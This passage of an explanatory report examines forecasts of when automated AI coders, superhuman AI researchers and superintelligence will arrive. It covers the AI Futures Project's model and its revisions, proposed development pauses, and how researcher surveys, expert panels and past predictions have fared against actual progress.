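The required uplift affects the date least, even though it looks like the most arbitrary number. This is the main advantage of forecasting from uplift rather than from time horizons, where people's guesses about the required length differ by a factor of a thousand. But the present uplift is also very uncertain. METR's trial measured 1.04 to 1.2, with a known bias towards low values, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4.

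**Research taste.** Once AI does the coding, a company can carry out experiments faster but soon runs short of computing power. Progress then depends on research taste, the skill of choosing better experiments. The model tracks how AI's taste compares with the human range, in which the best researchers get about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. The wait for a superhuman AI researcher depends on how good AI's taste is when the automated coder arrives, how fast it improves, and how much the shortage of computing power slows the company.

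**Feedback.** Better taste improves the algorithms, which in turn improve taste. This loop speeds up if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, as in the equation for a compounding speed-up. The group summarises this by comparing how long each doubling of research speed takes with how long the previous one took. In the December 2025 version's median case, taste alone made each doubling take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time.

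Small changes in this ratio have a large effect. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take 19 months. If each later one takes 120% as long, ten doublings take 13 years. The full model's results fall between these extremes more often than this arithmetic suggests, because the company also keeps buying chips.

The model then converts research ability into general ability to estimate when top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence will arrive. These dates are less trustworthy than the ones for coding and research because the model doesn't represent settings such as hospitals and courtrooms, or separately account for the supply of data about them.

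The computer repeats the simulation many times, each time drawing a new set of inputs from the ranges the forecasters supplied. The model's probability that a milestone is reached by a given year is the fraction of runs that reach it by then.

### What the inputs rest on

According to the AI Futures Project, only some of the model's inputs are grounded in data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

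| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Past growth in computing, time horizons and revenue | Measured |
| Future growth in computing and staff | Projected |
| Present labour uplift in coding | Judged, from conflicting measurements |
| Time horizon, uplift or revenue an automated coder needs | Judged |
| Gap in taste between the best and the median researcher | Judged, with some help from early tests |
| Speed at which AI's taste improves | Inferred partly from how fast AI passed through the human range on other tasks |
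| Conversion of research skill into general ability | A very rough guess |

The forecasters also adjust the results. In December 2025 Lifland's median from the model was late 2030 for an automated coder, but he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He also shortened his estimate of the time from automated coder to superintelligence, raising from 43% to 60% the chance that it takes under three years, partly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds better chips. In August Halstead dealt with the same omission by capping the transition to top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years in most of his simulations.

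People who use the same model and talk to each other constantly therefore reach quite different final forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave these dates for an automated coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

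They nearly agreed about how soon it could happen. But their 90% dates were 40 years apart, because they disagreed about how likely it was that something would go badly wrong with the trend.

### Criticism of the 2025 version

The best-known critic of the model behind *AI 2027* is a blogger who writes as titotal. In a 2025 critique, titotal focused on the model's superexponential curve and found little justification for it in theory or past data. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together take only 45 more, so the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether the AI starts out able to do one-second tasks or one-hour tasks. The forecast therefore depends very little on how capable AI is today, which is a serious flaw in a method supposedly based on measurements of AI.

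The forecasters kept the superexponential option in the new model, though users can switch it off. The choice of curve is still a judgement that changes the predicted date by years.

Other critics question whether we can learn much about AI research from time horizons. They think an AI that can finish a year-long software project might still be unable to replace a research team, and that the trend rests on few data points. The forecasters have partly conceded this by giving most weight to labour uplift instead. They have also admitted that it is increasingly doubtful that a single number for training computation can determine what a model can do.

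The group itself found several mistakes in the 2025 version. That version assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, which ignored that ideas get harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way from present systems to a superhuman coder. The new version gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder) on Lifland's median inputs, whereas the old one gave January 2027. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows.

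| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The first change now looks doubtful, since METR's report suggests that AI is helping a lot before it has fully automated coding. Even so, the old version's assumption about diminishing returns was wrong. Removing one error can make a forecast worse if that error was offsetting another.

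FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was the most conservative contributor to the original timeline, with a date of 2032 for the superhuman coder. By January 2026 the other forecasters had moved much closer to that date, but they moved their dates earlier again after seeing new evidence. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test such models as thoroughly as economists and climate scientists test theirs, by challenging the main assumptions, publishing how the results change, and comparing predictions with events. So far, bloggers in their spare time and the forecasters themselves have done much of this work.

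### November 2026: using a model that has just been wrong

METR's November report was the hardest test of the model. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the probability of this was below 4% in all three forecasters' versions of the model.

The forecasters didn't have time to build a new model, so they filtered the old one, keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The runs had unusual inputs; in a typical one, AI's research taste matched the median human researcher's by September.

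They then added a second condition, an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May. This made the dates later, because a run that reaches 1.7 in November has usually been accelerating very steeply, and a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is gentler.

Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from evidence. If the model is right about how AI research works and wrong only about some inputs, the surviving runs show which inputs fit the evidence and what they imply. High acceleration today implies that AI's research taste is better than the forecasters thought, and therefore that a superhuman researcher will arrive earlier. The forecasters couldn't have reliably worked out the size of that effect in their heads.

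But filtering can't test whether the model is right. Suppose that before November a forecaster saw an 80% chance that the model was broadly correct and a 20% chance that it was missing something important. The observed acceleration had a 4% chance under the model. Suppose it had a 30% chance if the model was missing something. The two explanations now have weights of 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the chance that the model is broadly correct falls to 35%, and the February date applies only within that 35%. The numbers are invented, but any forecaster who sees an event that had a 4% chance under a model should trust that model less, and filtering leaves out this step. Whatever the model is missing could make the true date earlier or later. For example, if Anthropic's acceleration came largely from extra experiment compute, it might fade once the company runs out of chips to reassign.

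The filter also treats 1.7 as certain, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of a 1.3-fold speed-up, its own contribution would be only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising. A forecaster who trusted the model at all before November should therefore lean towards the lower end of METR's range. Filtering on the central estimate instead keeps the model's most extreme runs.

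Lifland and colleagues didn't rely on the filtered model alone. They compared it with several simple extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
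| Staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The simple methods need far fewer assumptions, and they all give dates within about a year of one another, so the case for 2027 doesn't depend entirely on the filtered model. But they aren't independent, because most of them rely on evidence from a single company and all of them assume that a recent trend will continue into work that AI hasn't yet done. The forecasters' own conclusion, that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive sometime in 2027, is more cautious than the February date. It still seems somewhat too confident, given that their model has just failed and they couldn't settle on a reason in their preliminary analysis.

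### Deliberate slowdown

Most forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, so predicting the actual date also requires estimating what companies and governments will do.

Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve model-weight security and alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

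The effect on dates is far smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the postponement. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms and running smaller experiments during the delay, so pretraining starts with better methods. One reader of StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The estimate doesn't cover that move, which could matter more than the delay if progress is limited by researchers' time.

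Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. Companies could still train the next model during the wait, but could use only older AI to help.

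Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model with such a waiting period and got results similar to Lifland's.

| Measure | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
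| 60-day wait | About 2 months later, for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months later, for 60–90 days | 126 days later |

The total delay is longer than one wait because the rule applies again to each new model. It is much shorter than all the waits combined because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. A law that took a year to pass would have less effect on a forecast of 2027, and none if the milestone came before the law did.

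Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposed wait would add far less time than that. Longer waits might add that much, and the AI Futures Project has discussed one in which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

The delay also depends on the details of such a rule. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then test that version for at least ten days, and eventually perhaps 90, before using it for anything else. Training could continue during the test. annawang argues that if the rule also stopped training, companies would submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate until training resumed.

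For someone whose median date is in the 2030s, a four-month delay is small compared with the uncertainty. A pause of several years would matter to almost everyone's forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that progress is fast enough for superintelligence by 2030, and a 25% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it. If the two are independent, the chance of superintelligence by 2030 falls from 50% to 37.5%. But governments are more likely to act when AI is visibly advancing fast. If the chance of a pause is 40% when progress is fast and 10% when it is slow, the overall chance of a pause is still 25%, but the chance of superintelligence by 2030 falls to 30%.

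## How well past forecasts and surveys have done

Every model of AI progress relies on some guessed numbers, so it matters how accurate such guesses have been. Early AI researchers expected human-level AI far too soon. In the last few years, most forecasters have instead underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### Early predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, thought the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

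Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Forecasters may favor dates about 20 years away because they are near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to them. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and both resembled predictions that had already failed.

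The failed predictions are weaker evidence against forecasters than they seem, because until an event happens, every prediction whose date has passed is wrong, even if the event is close. The clustering of forecasts around similar waits is stronger evidence, because forecasters who knew something about the date should have given shorter waits as time went on.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. The table shows the dates by which respondents thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving. It also includes results from a separate 2019 survey that used a similar milestone.

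| Survey | Respondents' combined median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (352 people) | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 (738 people) | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 (2,778 people) | 2047 | 24 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) shows that the date researchers forecast hardly moved for six years. The date then jumped by twelve years in a little over a year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. It's unlikely that so much of the relevant evidence arrived in that one year, so researchers had probably either been slow to react to earlier progress or overreacted to a famous product.

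Individual researchers' answers also change over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 follow-up with some of the people surveyed in 2016. Their combined forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57.

Survey forecasts for the same milestone can vary with the wording of the question and the method used to combine the answers. AI Impacts asks some people for the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance within fixed numbers of years (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Answers to the fixed-years question tend to imply later dates. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024). For example, if three people give an event a 90%, 20% and 10% chance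 by some year, the average is 40% but the median is 20%. The 2016 result appears as 2061 in one publication and 2058 in another.

Some researchers object to the survey's questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and only around 14% answered. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias by seniority or country less of a concern, but it doesn't show whether people who expect high-level machine intelligence soon were more likely to answer.

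The surveys are more useful for showing how researchers' assumptions differ from those behind the earliest forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that half the respondents to a 2016 survey thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and only 29% thought it was probably right. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

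AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the results of its December 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Three months later the AAAI published a survey of 475 researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). Critics of deep learning often cite this result, but it concerns scaling alone, so a respondent who doubted that scaling would be enough could still, like Hassabis, expect AGI within about five years. It is also an opinion about the approaches of early 2025.

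### An expert panel and a public forecasting site

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers who regularly answer new questions. It also asks members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

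In its June 2026 report, the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is well short of superintelligence. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives the experts' median date as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates are conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

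The experts' expectations of AI's impact had risen slightly over the previous nine months. The institute had asked them and the superforecasters to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The next round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered harms rather than arrival dates.

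Questions about what a panel will think are easy to misread. In the first round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. But an answer of 60% for moderate progress could come from someone who is certain progress will be moderate but expects 40% of the panel to call it something else, or from someone who expects the panel to be unanimous but gives moderate progress only a 60% chance. The institute corrected its report after readers complained, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

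Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, have moved much further than those of experts. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for its "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI, neither of which is close to superintelligence, fell from about 50 years away to about five.

- **Weak AGI** has to pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, get 90% on a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, score as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.
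- **Strong AGI** has to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average 90% on a broad academic exam with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

In both cases a single system has to meet every requirement, so a date for strong AGI depends partly on when someone chooses to have a capable language model build a toy Ferrari. Forecasts from surveys, crowds and models have all moved earlier, but these methods are only partly independent because everyone involved has been watching the same AI systems. Sarma and colleagues treat the methods as independent and take some comfort from the shared shift.

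### Forecasts that can be scored

In October, Benjamin Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, checked his own and other people's forecasts. The table combines his results with a few others. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are sets of very hard problems in mathematics and programming, and SWE-bench Verified is an older programming test. The time horizon is for software tasks at an 80% success rate.

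| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by early May |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
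| Work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% by the end of 2025 (a separate survey) | 81% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most other people's, so the typical panellist did even worse. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the forecasts of an earlier group, who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, were also too low. The top FrontierMath score had passed their median forecast for the end of 2025 by the end of 2024.

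The biggest miss was in mathematics. The survey asked researchers when AI would solve problems as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, about 28 years before their median date, OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

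The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better on a similar question. In *Wave 2* (2025), the median estimate among 277 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 6% a year, and OpenAI announced its solution only about a year after the survey. Events that unlikely do happen, so this result alone wouldn't show that the panel was badly wrong, but it looks worse alongside the other misses.

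Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to eighteen months would have done well. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which is sensible for elections and wars but helps little with a technology changing this fast. By 2026 they seem to have adjusted, since their dates for AGI and for an eight-hour time horizon were earlier than the experts'.

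Expertise didn't help much in an older tournament either. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, although that average covers much more than AI.

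### Bold predictions have mostly come too early

A different selection of forecasts gives nearly the opposite picture. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public predictions, five of which had come due by September. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was right. The other four set dates that were too early: Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists becoming obsolete, Elon Musk's about AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code.

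The two records are compatible because predictions tend to become famous by being extreme. A list of famous predictions will therefore contain many that were too early, while a panel's median leaves the extreme ones out. Some of the misses were also fairly close. Amodei's prediction was badly wrong for the world as a whole, but it was perhaps only a year early for his own company, since Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code by May 2026.

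A prediction can also be too vague to score. The investor Nathan Benaich grades his own predictions in his annual *State of AI Report*, and he rated last year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. This year's final prediction is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how Benaich will grade it, since it comes without a definition.

### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it gave numbers for many things besides superintelligence. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened, and calculated how fast progress had been relative to each prediction. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, meaning that twelve months of predicted progress took about eighteen. They raised the figure to 75% in July. According to Todd, it was 70–90% by August. He considers the scenario one of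 the most accurate forecasts of the period.

The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion as predicted, but over about six months instead of two. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. Labour uplift from AI was also behind the forecast, mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated it at the start.

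The overall grade of 65% is less exact than it looks, partly because it depends on how the authors combined these results. They averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On time horizons, progress was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the curve on the original graph contained an error and didn't match the authors' model.

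The authors calculated that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, progress from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected computing and staff to grow more slowly, they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Then in November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This is a single measure, which can be ahead even when the average is behind, but it matters more for the date of superintelligence than a company's valuation does.

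The scenario has a good record, and it was famous long before anyone could know how it would turn out, so people didn't single it out because its predictions had come true. But most of its successes concern revenue, computing and the early use of agents. Nobody can yet check its central prediction, that automated AI research will quickly lead to superintelligence.

### How far to move the experts' dates

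If forecasters have kept underestimating AI, it seems reasonable to move their dates for AGI earlier, though their record doesn't establish how much earlier. The table applies four of their errors to the panel's median of 2050, which was about 24 years away when the experts gave it.

| Error | Correction | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath reached 94% over three years before Todd expected 97% | Subtract three years | 2047 |
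| Time horizons are on course for about two doublings in eight months, not 1.2 | Divide the wait by 1.7 | 2040 |
| FrontierMath took about one year instead of five | Divide the wait by 5 | 2031 |
| A famous open problem took two years instead of thirty | Divide the wait by 15 | 2028 |

These are all arguably fair ways to learn from the same record, and they cover nearly the whole range of serious forecasts. The first and third use the same test.

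The misses also reflect fewer separate mistakes than they appear to. Todd attributes most of his own to not knowing in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last. He guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Anyone who made that guess would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once.

He also misjudged how scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% on a test roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, as does going from 10% to 20%, while going from 10% to 12% raises them by less than a quarter. Someone who expects scores to rise by equal percentage points will therefore guess far too low in the middle of the curve, where FrontierMath was. This was a mistake about tests, so it is no reason to change a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

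Forecasters did better at predicting slower-moving things. Most expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Benchmarks mostly measure abilities that AI gains early, but the panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the jobs AI masters last. Large errors about FrontierMath are therefore consistent with AGI arriving in 2030, and also with AI proving every famous conjecture by then but still being unable to manage a hospital.

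So the record justifies moving the surveyed dates some years earlier and giving more weight to people who expected fast progress, but not adopting their dates for superintelligence, which has no past cases to score. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Whether alarming evidence counts for too much

Tadepalli thinks people in AI safety now have the opposite problem. When METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, some of them wrote that they felt physically ill, and many immediately moved their dates earlier. He finds their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field caused no comparable move towards later dates, though he considers it evidence against a runaway lead for the companies with the best internal models.

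Probability theory limits one-sided updating. Suppose that before METR's report, a forecaster gave a 30% chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and a 25% chance to METR finding a large speed-up. If that finding would raise the forecast to 60%, then its absence must lower the forecast to 20%, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. It would be inconsistent to move to 60% after that finding but stay at 30% without it.

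Nobody has measured how many people break this rule. Tadepalli's evidence is mostly posts he saw, and frightened people post more than calm ones. The institute's panel seems to have the opposite tendency. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, as AI repeatedly beat forecasts, 74% of its members' ratings of AI's future impact moved by no more than one point. His warning applies best to the small group that follows every METR report and changed its forecast dates by a year or more within days in November.
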